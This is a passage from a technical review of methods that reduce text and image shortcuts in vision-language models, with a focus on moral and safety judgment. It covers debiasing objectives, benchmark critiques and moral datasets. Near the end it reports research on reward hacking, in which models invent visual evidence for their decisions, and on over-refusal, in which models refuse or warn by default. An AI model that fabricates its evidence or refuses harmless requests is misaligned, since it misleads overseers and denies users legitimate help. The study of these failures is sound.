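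Training text-only and image-only models on the finished dataset would reveal some of these patterns. But neither would have revealed the literal-caption shortcut in Hateful Memes, because detecting that a caption describes its picture requires both inputs. To find shortcuts like that one, researchers need test items from people who had no part in making the training data.

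## Reducing shortcuts by changing the training objective

Researchers can change the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, without collecting new examples. Some objectives reduce what a model learns from examples whose answers can be predicted from the text alone. Others remove the text's effect from the final answer or train the model to depend on the image. Most of this work comes from research on visual question answering and hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image.

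The usual test is VQA-CP, where "CP" stands for "changing priors". It splits the VQA v2 data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Models that have memorized the common training answers do badly, and the standard models in the studies below score 38–40%.

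### Training beside a text-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that can learn only the shortcut. On VQA-CP it receives just the type of question, such as "What color is". They then train the main model in combination with it:

p̂(*c*) ∝ p(*c*) · b(*c*)

Here p(*c*) is the main model's probability for answer *c*, b(*c*) is the text-only model's, and ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model until the combined prediction p̂ is right. After training, the researchers use the main model alone.

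Suppose the text-only model gives the verdict "wrong" a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability of "wrong" is then 0.9. The gradient on the main model's score for the correct verdict is 1 minus the combined probability of that verdict, so it is 0.1 if the label is "wrong" and 0.9 if it is "acceptable". In ordinary training it would be 0.5 either way. The main model therefore learns most from the items where the text is misleading.

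If nine in ten items with this wording are labeled "wrong", each of the nine pulls the main model toward "wrong" by 0.1 and the tenth pulls it toward "acceptable" by 0.9, so the pulls cancel. Unless the picture helps to tell the items apart, the main model favors neither answer. The text-only model holds the association between wording and label, and the researchers discard that model.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar method. It multiplies the main model's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the question alone. In the paper's example, the question asks for the colour of a banana and the text favours "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the multiplication lowers the training loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little. If it is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The method raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.5% to 47.1%.

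Clark and colleagues' plain product of the two models' probabilities raised accuracy on VQA-CP only from 39.2% to 39.9%. Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the text cue and the remaining evidence are independent once we know the label. When they are not, the main model can learn to cancel out the text-only model. Clark and colleagues showed this on an artificial text task with three labels. They added one symbol that usually indicated the label and a second that marked when the first was random. In the random cases, the main model should have given the label suggested by the first symbol a probability of one third, but it gave only 22.5% because it had learned to treat that symbol as evidence against the label.

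Their solution, called learned-mixin, lets the model decide how much the text-only prediction should count for each item *x*:

p̂(*c*) ∝ p(*c*) · b(*c*)^g(*x*)

If g(*x*) is 0, the text-only model has no effect, and if it is 1, the result is the plain product. On the artificial task, g fell to 0 when the cue was random and averaged 1.9 otherwise, and the model stopped predicting against the cue. On VQA-CP, accuracy rose to 48.7%. Adding a penalty that discourages the model from setting g to 0 raised it to 52.1%, but the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test set.

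### Subtracting the effect of the text

Discarding the text-only model also discards useful information. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, point out that a question about the colour of bananas does two things. It favours "yellow", which may be wrong for this picture, but it also narrows the answers down to colours. They keep the text-only part of the model when it answers, and subtract its effect:

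debiased score = score(text, image, combination) − score(text, nothing, nothing)

The model has separate parts for the text, the image and the two together. When a part receives no input, the model replaces its output with a constant that is the same for every answer. The model then chooses the answer whose score rises most when the image is added.

In the version adapted from RUBi, the debiased score for an answer is (*z* − *c*) · *s*, where *z* is the main model's score, *c* the constant and *s* the number between 0 and 1 calculated from the question. An answer that makes no sense for the question has a small *s*, so it stays unlikely. This change raised RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP from 47.1% to 54.7%. Niu and colleagues' own best version, which adds the three parts' outputs before taking a logarithm, reached 55.1%.

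### Comparing the same answer with two pictures

Current VLMs often go through preference training, where a different objective is needed. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. It starts from a measure of how much training has raised the probability of an answer *y*, given an image *m* and a request *q*:

r(*m*, *q*, *y*) = β · ln[π(*y* | *m*, *q*) / π₀(*y* | *m*, *q*)]

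where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, and β is a constant. If *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

−ln σ(r(*m*, *q*, *y*⁺) − r(*m*, *q*, *y*⁻))

where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, even if the model tells them apart by their wording and never uses the picture.

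Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found evidence that this happens. They trained Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of hallucination. The researchers therefore added a second loss, in which the request and the answer stay the same and only the picture changes:

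−ln σ(r(*m*, *q*, *y*⁺) − r(*m*⁻, *q*, *y*⁺))

The degraded picture *m*⁻ is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original. A model that ignores pictures can't reduce this loss, because both terms would be equal. A third loss, −ln σ(r(*m*, *q*, *y*⁺)), discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely than it was before training.

Bunny scored 2.96 out of 6 on MMHalBench with the full method, compared with 2.28 with standard DPO, and the share of its answers with hallucinations was 42% instead of 56%. Without the loss that compares pictures, it scored only 2.36. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters improved less, from 2.14 to 2.39.

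Bunny improved most on questions that assume something false about the picture, where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. These questions come closest to testing for a text shortcut, because their wording points to the wrong answer. But on questions about the attributes of objects, its score fell from 3.92 before any preference training to 3.08. On another benchmark, Bunny mentioned 67% of the objects in the pictures, down from 74% with standard DPO. Some of the reduction in hallucination may therefore come from describing less.

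The same comparison could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model would get a larger reward for a correct answer if degrading the picture made that answer less likely. This is a problem when the picture should not influence the answer, because the model would still get a larger reward for relying on it.

### Which shortcut each method targets

As published, all these methods treat the text as the shortcut. Each has a counterpart that would treat the image as the shortcut instead.

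| Method | Against text shortcuts | Possible version against image shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two models | multiply by a text-only model's prediction | multiply by an image-only model's prediction |
| Subtraction | subtract the score from the text alone | subtract the score from the image alone |
| Preference training | same request and answer, degraded picture | same picture and answer, altered request |

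The right-hand column is an extrapolation, though parts of it resemble existing work. Niu and colleagues train an image-only part alongside the text-only one, but subtract only the text's effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that their comparison could help wherever a model has several inputs and neglects one. But removing the effects of both text and image would leave only their interaction and discard legitimate evidence.

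The choice between the columns should depend on which way a model errs, and this can vary widely between tasks even for one model. When Deng and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL with false passages, its text preference was 70% on mathematics problems but 3% when it had to identify a website's brand.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, offer a simple way to check whether a model relies more on text or images. They swapped either the written notes or the images between medical cases with opposite diagnoses. In six open VLMs, swapping the text generally reversed far more correct answers than swapping the image. For Qwen2-VL on chest X-rays, swapping the text changed the answer from right to wrong in more than 75% of all cases. But an X-ray report is a radiologist's reading of the image, so following it is often reasonable.

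### Whether the gains come from the pictures

The main objection to the first two families concerns VQA-CP itself. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) noticed that the answer frequencies in its test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. A method can therefore score well by avoiding answers that were common in training, without making better use of the picture.

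They demonstrated this with a program that has no access to the picture and uses the question only to identify its type. It guesses at random but favours answers that were rare in training. The table compares it with two debiasing methods and the model their developers applied them to.

| Method | All questions | Yes or no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12.8% | 43.2% |
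| RUBi | 47.1% | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% |
| Counterfactual subtraction, best version | 55.1% | 90.6% | 21.5% | 45.6% |
| Inverted random guessing | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |

All of RUBi's gain over the base model comes from yes-or-no and number questions, and blind guessing scores even higher than RUBi on both. On the remaining questions, where guessing fails because there are too many possible answers, RUBi is no better than the base model. Counterfactual subtraction gains 2.4 points on these remaining questions, but loses about one point with a different base model.

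Teney and colleagues also criticize how researchers had used the dataset. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers had used the test set to choose their settings. To check that a method did no harm on ordinary questions, they had usually retrained it on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, leaving less of a pattern to invert. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions. When they prevented a standard model from giving its first-choice answer, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the test set but fell from 79% to 44% on the held-out questions.

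In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) raise a related objection to another group of methods, which train a model to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. They trained models with two of these methods, HINT and SCR, but used irrelevant or random parts instead.

| Parts of the picture used in training | HINT | SCR |
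|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

HINT and SCR both improved on the base model's score of 40.1%, but it made no difference whether training pointed them to the right evidence. Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the visual guidance with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers toward zero, including the correct one. With the penalty applied to only 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9%. They conclude that these methods work by making the model forget the usual answers. The drop in accuracy on the training questions, from 84% to 70–76% with HINT and SCR, supports this.

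One reply to this second objection is that the test was unfair to the methods. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the visual features given to these models often lack the relevant information, so training a model to rely on them can't help much. When they corrected this, the methods became much more effective. This result supports guiding models to the right part of a picture, but doesn't show that the earlier gains came from that guidance.

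There are also replies to the criticism of the first two families. Niu and colleagues report accuracy on VQA-CP questions whose answers follow the training frequencies. One version of their method raised test accuracy from about 40% to 50% and still scored 65% on those questions, about what Teney and colleagues measured for the same kind of base model. A model that inverted the usual answers could not do both. The version with the highest test accuracy did worse on those questions, scoring 58%.

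The artificial task of Clark and colleagues avoids the problem of inverted answers because the cue in its test set is random, so answering against the cue works no better than following it. When the cue worked the same way throughout training, learned-mixin raised accuracy from 69% to 76%, close to the 79% of a model trained without the misleading cue. This is good evidence that the method can remove a known shortcut, though the task involved no pictures.

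Teney and colleagues found that a mild penalty could improve accuracy on the "other" questions by two points, but it lowered accuracy on the held-out ones by about two points. So changing the objective may still help despite the objection, but the large gains on VQA-CP are weak evidence of how much these methods improve a model's use of pictures.

This matters for moral judgment because the simplest moral task has only two possible answers, like the questions that were easiest to game. If researchers built a moral test set in which alarming wording usually went with acceptable actions, a model could score well by approving of any action described in alarming words. mDPO's loss doesn't depend on VQA-CP, but the evidence for it comes from three hallucination benchmarks, and describing a scene accurately is only part of judging it.

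### What happens when the text is right

All three families of methods could discount text that should determine the verdict. For the job candidate who lies in an interview, a text-only model might give "wrong" a probability of 0.99. In the product method, an undecided main model would then receive a gradient of 0.01 from this item, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. A VLM that already judges lying to be wrong may continue to do so, but training would hardly reinforce that judgment. Training can even weaken it if the wording predicts the label only nine times in ten. If the text-only model and the main model both start at 0.9 for "wrong", their combined prediction is 0.99, which is too high for such items, so training lowers the main model's confidence.

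Clark and colleagues note that their method reduces the main model's need to solve examples that the text-only model gets right, which in effect leaves the main model with less training data. In visual question answering, those examples mostly taught the model which answers are common, but in moral judgment they may be the ones that teach it that lying and cruelty are wrong.

Counterfactual subtraction can do worse than leave the model undecided. In the best-scoring version, an answer's score is ln σ(text + image + combination). Suppose the text part gives "wrong" 3 and "acceptable" −3, while the photograph of the interview adds 1 to each and so favours neither. Suppose also that the constant that replaces a missing input is zero.

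| | Wrong | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Score with text and picture | −0.02 | −2.13 |
| Score with text alone | −0.05 | −3.05 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Before the subtraction, the model would correctly call the lie wrong. Afterwards it chooses "acceptable", because the score for "wrong" is already close to its maximum of zero and can hardly rise. A method with this property may do well when the usual answers become rare, as in VQA-CP, but would be dangerous when the text is usually right for good reason.

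The preference loss has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 with both the full interview photograph and the cropped one. With β at 0.1, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, raising the first probability to 1 would reduce the loss by only 0.0005, while lowering the second to 0.5 would reduce it by 0.034. Training thus encourages lower confidence that lying is wrong when the photograph shows less of the room. A reward for depending on the image would have the same effect.

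For preference training, part of the solution is to replace the cropped image with one that changes the verdict. For reading a book, one picture could show the reader driving a car, with "wrong" as the preferred answer, and the other could show the reader in an armchair. This would combine the new objective with the kind of counterfactual pairs used in data-side methods. No ordinary change of room makes the candidate's lie acceptable, so researchers would leave that item out of the comparison.

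### Switching the penalty on where it is needed

Modality-grounding labels suggest a similar solution for the product method. The following is a proposal, not a tested method. The combined prediction would become

p̂(*c*) ∝ p(*c*) · b(*c*)^*s*

with *s* set to 0 for items that people judged from the text and to 1 for items where they needed the picture. The interview would then produce the ordinary gradient of 0.5 in an undecided model. For the opened bottle of water, where the text sounds risky but people judged the action neutral, the penalty would stay on. If the text-only model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.9, the gradient toward the right verdict would be 0.9.

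Learned-mixin already has a switch of this kind, g(*x*), but on VQA-CP it was higher when the text-only model was likely to be right (a rank correlation of 0.77). If the same happened with moral items, the method would discount the text most when the text was most reliable, as in the interview. A human label could distinguish whether wording predicts the verdict because it describes the wrong or only because it tends to appear with it.

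The MORALISE labels are not enough for this method, although Lin and colleagues offered them for debiasing. The penalty would be turned off for text-centric items. It would do almost nothing for image-centric items, because a text-only model has no written scenario to learn from and would give nearly the same prediction every time. The method needs items whose wording suggests one verdict and whose picture supports another.

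MM-SCALE is more suitable, because people needed the picture to judge most of its written actions. Researchers would have to adapt the formula to MM-SCALE's five-point ratings, or to an objective such as ListMLE, which trains a model to rank several actions. They should also limit the text-only model's training to items where people needed the picture. Otherwise it would also learn from items that people could judge from the text alone, and the penalty could remove knowledge that applies to both kinds of item.

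If annotators wrongly marked an item as "both" when the text alone settles it, training would discount legitimate evidence, and the opposite mistake would leave a shortcut uncorrected. The labels are least reliable where people said the picture decided the matter, so setting *s* between 0 and 1, based on how many annotators needed the picture, may be safer than allowing only 0 or 1.

The model would also have to work without labels after training. In the artificial task, a symbol in the input marked when the model should use the cue. Moral items have no such symbol, so the model would have to infer from the action and the scene whether the picture could change the verdict. It might instead learn a new shortcut, such as treating the text as decisive whenever it contains the word "lies".

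The study by Shrestha and colleagues suggests a control for such an experiment. Researchers could train one model with the real labels and another with the same labels shuffled among the items, then compare both with a model trained under a constant penalty. If the shuffled labels worked as well as the real ones, the improvement would not come from information about which evidence people used.

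## Models trained on moral judgments of images and text

Few researchers have trained models on moral judgments that involve pictures. In one such study, reported in the first version of the MM-SCALE paper (February 2026), Park and colleagues fine-tuned four VLMs, none much larger than 7 billion parameters, on people's ratings and compared three training objectives. Binary training teaches the model to classify each action as acceptable or unacceptable. Pairwise training teaches it which of two actions people rated higher, and listwise training uses the ranking of all the actions written for a picture.

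### Learning the order of actions

The listwise objective was ListMLE. Suppose people rank *n* actions from most to least acceptable, and the model gives the action in place *i* a score *s*ᵢ. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ ln[exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))]

Each fraction is the probability of picking the right action next from those that remain, if higher-scored actions are more likely to be picked. For example, if people rank three actions A, B, C but the model scores them 1, 2 and 0, the probability of picking A first is 2.72/(2.72 + 7.39 + 1), or about 0.24. The probability of then picking B before C is 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. The negative logarithms of the two probabilities add up to a loss of about 1.53. If the model swapped its scores for A and B, the loss would fall to about 0.72.

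Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters reached an NDCG@5 of 0.89 after listwise training, 0.86 after pairwise training and 0.76 after binary training. Listwise training did slightly worse than pairwise on what the paper calls the unsafe rate (0.42 against 0.39, where lower is better). Binary training predictably scored lowest on NDCG@5, which measures ranking, because it discards most of the order.

The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because NDCG@5 depends heavily on how long the lists are and how far apart the ratings are. Random ordering averages 0.93 in the earlier example with ratings of 4, 3 and 2, but 0.86 if the ratings are 5, 3 and 1. The revised paper drops the training study, and the six models it tests score 0.93–0.95 without any training on MM-SCALE. The dataset changed between versions, so these scores don't show that training made models worse, but they do mean that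 a score of 0.89 is little evidence of how well a model learned to judge.

### What a shared picture can teach

All the actions in a list have the same picture. Suppose the model's score for an action is the sum of a text effect *t*ᵢ, an image effect *v* and an interaction *w*ᵢ. Since *v* is the same for every action in the list, it cancels:

exp(*t*ᵢ + *v* + *w*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t*ⱼ + *v* + *w*ⱼ) = exp(*t*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ)

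The model can therefore lower the loss by using the words alone or by learning how the words and the picture interact. Learning that every action is worse in one scene than in another does not lower the loss. The same is true of pairwise training when both actions belong to the same picture.

As in the revised paper's ordering test, sharing a picture across examples rules out image shortcuts but not text shortcuts. The loss also doesn't correct a model that already rates everything in a dark alley too low.

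In binary training, a model judges each item separately, which makes image shortcuts possible again. In the revised MM-SCALE dataset, Stable Diffusion produced 4,331 of the pictures and DALL·E 3 the other 4,113, and the distributions of ratings for the two sets differ by up to 15.7 percentage points. A model that recognized the generator's style could improve its guesses without understanding the scene. Listwise training would remove this incentive, because a list never mixes generators.

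In lists that pair one action with several pictures, the text effect would cancel instead, leaving only the image effect and the interaction. MM-SCALE has no such lists, and Park and colleagues now say its images are intended only for evaluation.

The study left the modality-grounding labels out of its alignment loss, so it did not use them to correct shortcuts. A model can partly learn to predict these labels, since a classifier reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for always guessing the most common label. The paper mentions an optional loss term for the labels but gives no results for it. It also doesn't report the ranking results separately for actions that people judged from the text, the image or both. The published scores therefore can't show whether training improved the models only on actions that can be judged from the wording, or mainly on those that depend on the picture.

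### Images and captions with the same moral label

*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) fine-tunes CLIP's image and text encoders directly on moral labels, so that items with similar moral content get similar vectors. The labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An item can show a virtue, a vice or neither for each foundation.

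The training loss combines CLIP's original objective, which matches images with their captions, with a moral term:

L = (1 − λ)·L(CLIP) + λ·L(moral)

L(moral) = average of (similarity of the image and text vectors − moral similarity)²

moral similarity = 2 · (labels in common / labels found in either) − 1

The moral similarity is 1 if the image and the caption have exactly the same labels and −1 if they have none in common. If an image is labeled with care and loyalty and a caption only with care, they share one of two labels, so their similarity is 0. The moral term compares each image only with the captions of other images. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for λ worked best.

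To test the result, Condez and colleagues used one item as a query and checked whether the model ranked items with the same moral label near the top. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 100 if all of these items come first. The middle row is a control that shows the effect of training on the same pictures and captions without the labels.

| Model | Image to image | Text to text | Image to text | Text to image |
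|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.1 | 38.7 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| CLIP, same training data without labels | 42.4 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| MoralCLIP | 71.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 66.8 |

The labels clearly made the difference, but it is less certain how well they reflect human judgment. Of the 15,000 training pictures, 2,401 came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a collection of photographs that people had rated for moral content. An image classifier trained on SMID labeled the other 84%. On 200 pictures that people also labeled, the classifier's agreement with the majority, corrected for chance, was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority. People also agreed poorly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.42. Condez and colleagues conclude that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns. That seems fair for care but not for authority, where the classifier did no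 better than chance.

The captions limit the study more than the labels do. A captioning model generated each caption from its picture, and the caption inherited the picture's labels. The text therefore never adds a fact missing from the picture, and the two never support different verdicts. In one variant, the researchers swapped captions, but only between pictures with matching labels, so the swapped pairs also agreed.

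With shared labels, the model thus learns to recognize when an image and a text have similar moral content, but not to judge what the two mean together. In the earlier example of the man and the child, the words "pulls her away by the arm" and the picture of oncoming traffic might each suggest harm. MoralCLIP would learn to place them close together, although in combination they describe a rescue.

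Inherited labels could even create text shortcuts. If a photograph gets a vice label because of something its caption leaves out, the text encoder learns to associate the caption's harmless words with vice. Condez and colleagues could check for this by having people label the captions without the pictures and comparing their labels with the inherited ones.

### Predicting people's ratings of photographs

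Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) also used SMID in *Visual moral inference and communication*. They predicted people's ratings of the dataset's 2,941 photographs from the picture, from a caption written by a commercial captioning system, or from both. The ratings covered how blameworthy or praiseworthy a picture is and how relevant it is to each of the five foundations. The table shows the average R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions explain.

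| Input | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Words of the caption, counted | 0.377 |
| Caption, best text encoder | 0.433 |
| Picture in greyscale | 0.586 |
| Picture in colour | 0.627 |
| Picture and caption | 0.632 |

Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that combining language and vision predicts moral ratings better than text alone, but almost all of the advantage comes from the picture. Adding the caption raised the average by only 0.005 and made the predictions for fairness slightly worse. We should expect this, because people rated the photographs without captions, and a generated caption can only repeat part of what the photograph shows.

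The method also can't learn how a text changes the meaning of a picture. The researchers added CLIP's vector for the caption, *t*, to its vector for the picture, *v*, and fitted a linear model with weights *w*. Apart from a rescaling of the vectors, the prediction is

*w*·(*v* + *t*) = *w*·*v* + *w*·*t*

This is an image effect plus a text effect with no interaction, so a given caption would raise or lower the rating by the same amount whatever the picture shows.

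That matters for the second half of the study, where Zhu and colleagues applied the combined model to photographs in the *New York Times*. The model had learned from captions that describe what is visible in the picture. The newspaper's captions, written by journalists, often add facts that no photograph can show, for example that children are receiving treatment after a gas attack. Nobody had collected moral ratings of these photographs, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't measure how well the model judged them.

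The drop of 0.04 for greyscale pictures shows that the predictions relied partly on colour. Colour can be legitimate evidence, as when it makes blood visible, but it may also just set a mood. Recolouring pictures without changing what happens in them, then collecting new ratings, would help to distinguish these two effects.

### Moral training on text alone

Moral datasets of text are much larger than those with images, so it would help if models could learn morality from sentences and apply it to pictures. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022) tried this with CLIP in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*. They trained a small classifier on CLIP's text vectors for more than 13,000 written scenarios, such as "I punched my friend", each labeled moral or immoral, and then applied it to CLIP's image vectors. Because CLIP gives a photograph of a punch a similar vector to a sentence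 about one, the classifier can recognize wrongdoing in photographs without having trained on any.

It got 74–79% of the written test scenarios right, depending on the version of CLIP. Its results on images varied far more. The table shows F-measures, which range from 0 to 1 and here give extra weight to finding the immoral images.

| Images | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
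| SMID photographs | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Violent and non-violent situations | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Sexual and non-sexual content | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Pornographic and neutral content | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Moral knowledge from text can thus carry over to images, but a good score on sentences doesn't guarantee that it will. The classifier also takes either a text or an image as input, never both. It may recognize a street fight, but it can't learn that an ordinary action described in text becomes wrong in the scene an image shows.

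More recent moral training still uses mostly text. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to move a language model toward utilitarian or deontological reasoning, and the shift generalized to cases outside the training data. The same training failed for virtue ethics. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026) merged existing moral datasets into one set of instructions and responses, and found that mixing it with general training data preserved a language model's other abilities. A VLM built on a language model with such training might retain that model's moral knowledge, but neither study tested this.

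Extensive safety training does not guarantee that a model will judge a dilemma the same way in text and in images. Yang and colleagues presented dilemmas in both formats to models chosen for their different amounts of safety training, from LLaVA, which had little, to commercial systems, which had a great deal. Images changed the verdicts of both LLaVA and GPT-4o-mini. The models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of safety training.

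### When the text gives the risk away

Safety researchers have compared text-only training with training on both images and text. Text-only training initially looked almost as good because, as *VLSBench* found, the written requests in many safety tests reveal the danger in the image. The paper calls this visual safety information leakage. For example, one item pairs a gambling scene with a request that mentions an online gambling site.

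To measure it, the researchers had a safety classifier judge each item with the picture and again with the text alone. On four widely used tests, the classifier judged between 31% and 91% of items unsafe with the picture. In each test, it judged fewer than 1% of items unsafe with the picture but not from the text alone. A classifier that makes little use of pictures would produce the same result, so the training experiments are stronger evidence.

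The researchers then built a test, also called VLSBench, of about 2,200 items without leakage. They rewrote harmful requests until the words sounded harmless and only the picture conveyed the danger. The table shows how often models refused or gave a warning on two tests with leakage and on the new one. All the training here is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

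| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench (no leakage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, before | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, text only | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, images and text | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, before | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, text only | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, images and text | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

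On the tests with leakage, text-only training was enough. Without leakage, it fell behind training on images and text by 7 points for LLaVA and 11 for Qwen2-VL. The paper concludes that training on both is preferable when the text doesn't reveal the danger. It puts less emphasis on how much text-only training still helped. The last column shows that it achieved about 83% of the improvement from training on both for Qwen2-VL, and about half for LLaVA.

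This could mean that a stronger model transfers what it learned from text to dangers it sees, or that training made Qwen2-VL cautious about everything. VLSBench can't distinguish the two, because the researchers filtered out the safe items, and a model that added a warning to every answer would score 100%. In one of the paper's experiments, removing the picture from 200 of the items raised the untrained Qwen2-VL's score from 16% to 29.5%, mostly because it refused more often. Without the picture, a harmless question contains no danger to notice, so the model probably refused because it couldn't see what the question was about.

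A moral test with the same design would have the same flaw. If every image-centric item showed a violation, training on written moral rules could raise the score just by making the model label more items as violations. To avoid this, the test would also need to pair each scene with actions that are acceptable in it, as in the groups of four described earlier.

*OmniGuard* (2025) presents more favourable evidence for transfer. It trained a guard model on some kinds of input (text, images, video or audio) and tested it on kinds left out of training. The model still recognized much of the unsafe content. Leaving out text also made it worse at judging harmful requests read aloud by a speech program, probably because the spoken and written requests contain the same words. This shows that a model can recognize the same harm in a different form, which is easier than recognizing that two harmless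 inputs are harmful together.

Another approach uses the models' sensitivity to text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that explicitly harmful wording is crucial for triggering the pattern of internal activity associated with caution. Its method extracts this pattern and adds a refined version when a harmless-sounding request comes with a picture that makes it dangerous. The refinement is meant to preserve useful answers, which matters because a stronger danger signal doesn't by itself help the model distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones.

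### Rewarding the verdict or the evidence

Several newer projects train VLMs on safety decisions or social norms, some with reinforcement learning. So far, no published result seems to show that such training made a model's moral verdicts less dependent on text or image shortcuts. The projects' designs show what would make reducing that dependence difficult.

*MoralReason* and *SafeGRPO* (2025), which trains VLMs on safety, both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

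Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model gives four answers about someone reading at the wheel of a moving car. In one, the reading is wrong because the person is driving. In another, it is wrong because reading around others is rude. In the other two, it is acceptable. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the values of A are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the irrelevant reason as strongly as the relevant one.

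*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this gap between the reward and what the researchers want. In its main task, which draws on nine safety datasets, the model must decide whether to answer or refuse. The paper names two main ways training can go wrong. The model may refuse harmless requests, or it may make the right decision but invent visual evidence for it. The second is close to a modality shortcut, because the model cites the picture in its reasons but can't have based its decision on what the picture shows. Rewarding the model for mentioning visual details would make this problem worse.

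*SafeGRPO* trains a model to describe the picture, then label the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe or unsafe. Because the labels have a fixed format, simple rules can check them during training. A moral version might use labels like these for three of the earlier examples.

| Item | Text alone | Picture alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying in a job interview | wrong | acceptable | wrong |
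| Reading at the wheel | acceptable | acceptable | wrong |
| Accepting the opened bottle | risky | acceptable | neutral |

Separate labels would let researchers reward a model for relying on the text in the interview and for changing its verdict on the bottle. But if most of the training items resembled the interview, the model could get nearly all the rewards by following the rule "object if either part is objectionable". That rule fails on both of the other items. Three labels therefore help only if the data include enough cases in which the combined verdict can't be worked out from the other two.

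Sometimes neither the text nor the picture contains the deciding fact. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, train a model to ask the user a question when a request and a picture that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The model uses its uncertainty and a learned estimate of the risk to decide when to ask. Safety has the most weight in the reward, and a penalty discourages needless refusals. The training dialogues include both safe and unsafe intentions, so always refusing is a poor strategy. When making a moral judgment, such a model could ask whether the car in the photograph is moving instead of guessing. But the user would answer in text, so a correct verdict afterwards wouldn't show that the model had learned to use the picture.

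Work on social norms comes closest to everyday morality. *NormViz* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL on 64,288 examples to judge whether the behavior in a picture follows a cultural norm, breaks it or is neutral. Before giving a verdict, the model describes the picture and explains why the behavior is or isn't appropriate. GPT-4o wrote the explanations used for training. Training the model to describe the picture first may improve recognition, which the researchers had identified as one of two obstacles. But the training teaches the model to write a plausible explanation followed by the right label, and the results from MM-SCALE show that a verdict may not depend on the visual details described before it. A better test would be to change the relevant detail in the picture and check both the explanation and the verdict.

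*NormAct* (2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to tell a household agent which unspoken norms apply to a scene. The training set has 1,100 generated pictures, 100 for each of eleven types of task. With so few types, the model could learn to recognize the type of scene and repeat the norm that goes with it. Training changed only the language part of the model. The vision encoder and the connector were frozen, so the encoder could not learn to pick up new visual details. Training also used only pictures. The agent's goal is added to the prompt only when the model is in use, so the model had no training examples of how the same scene calls for different behaviour when the goal changes.
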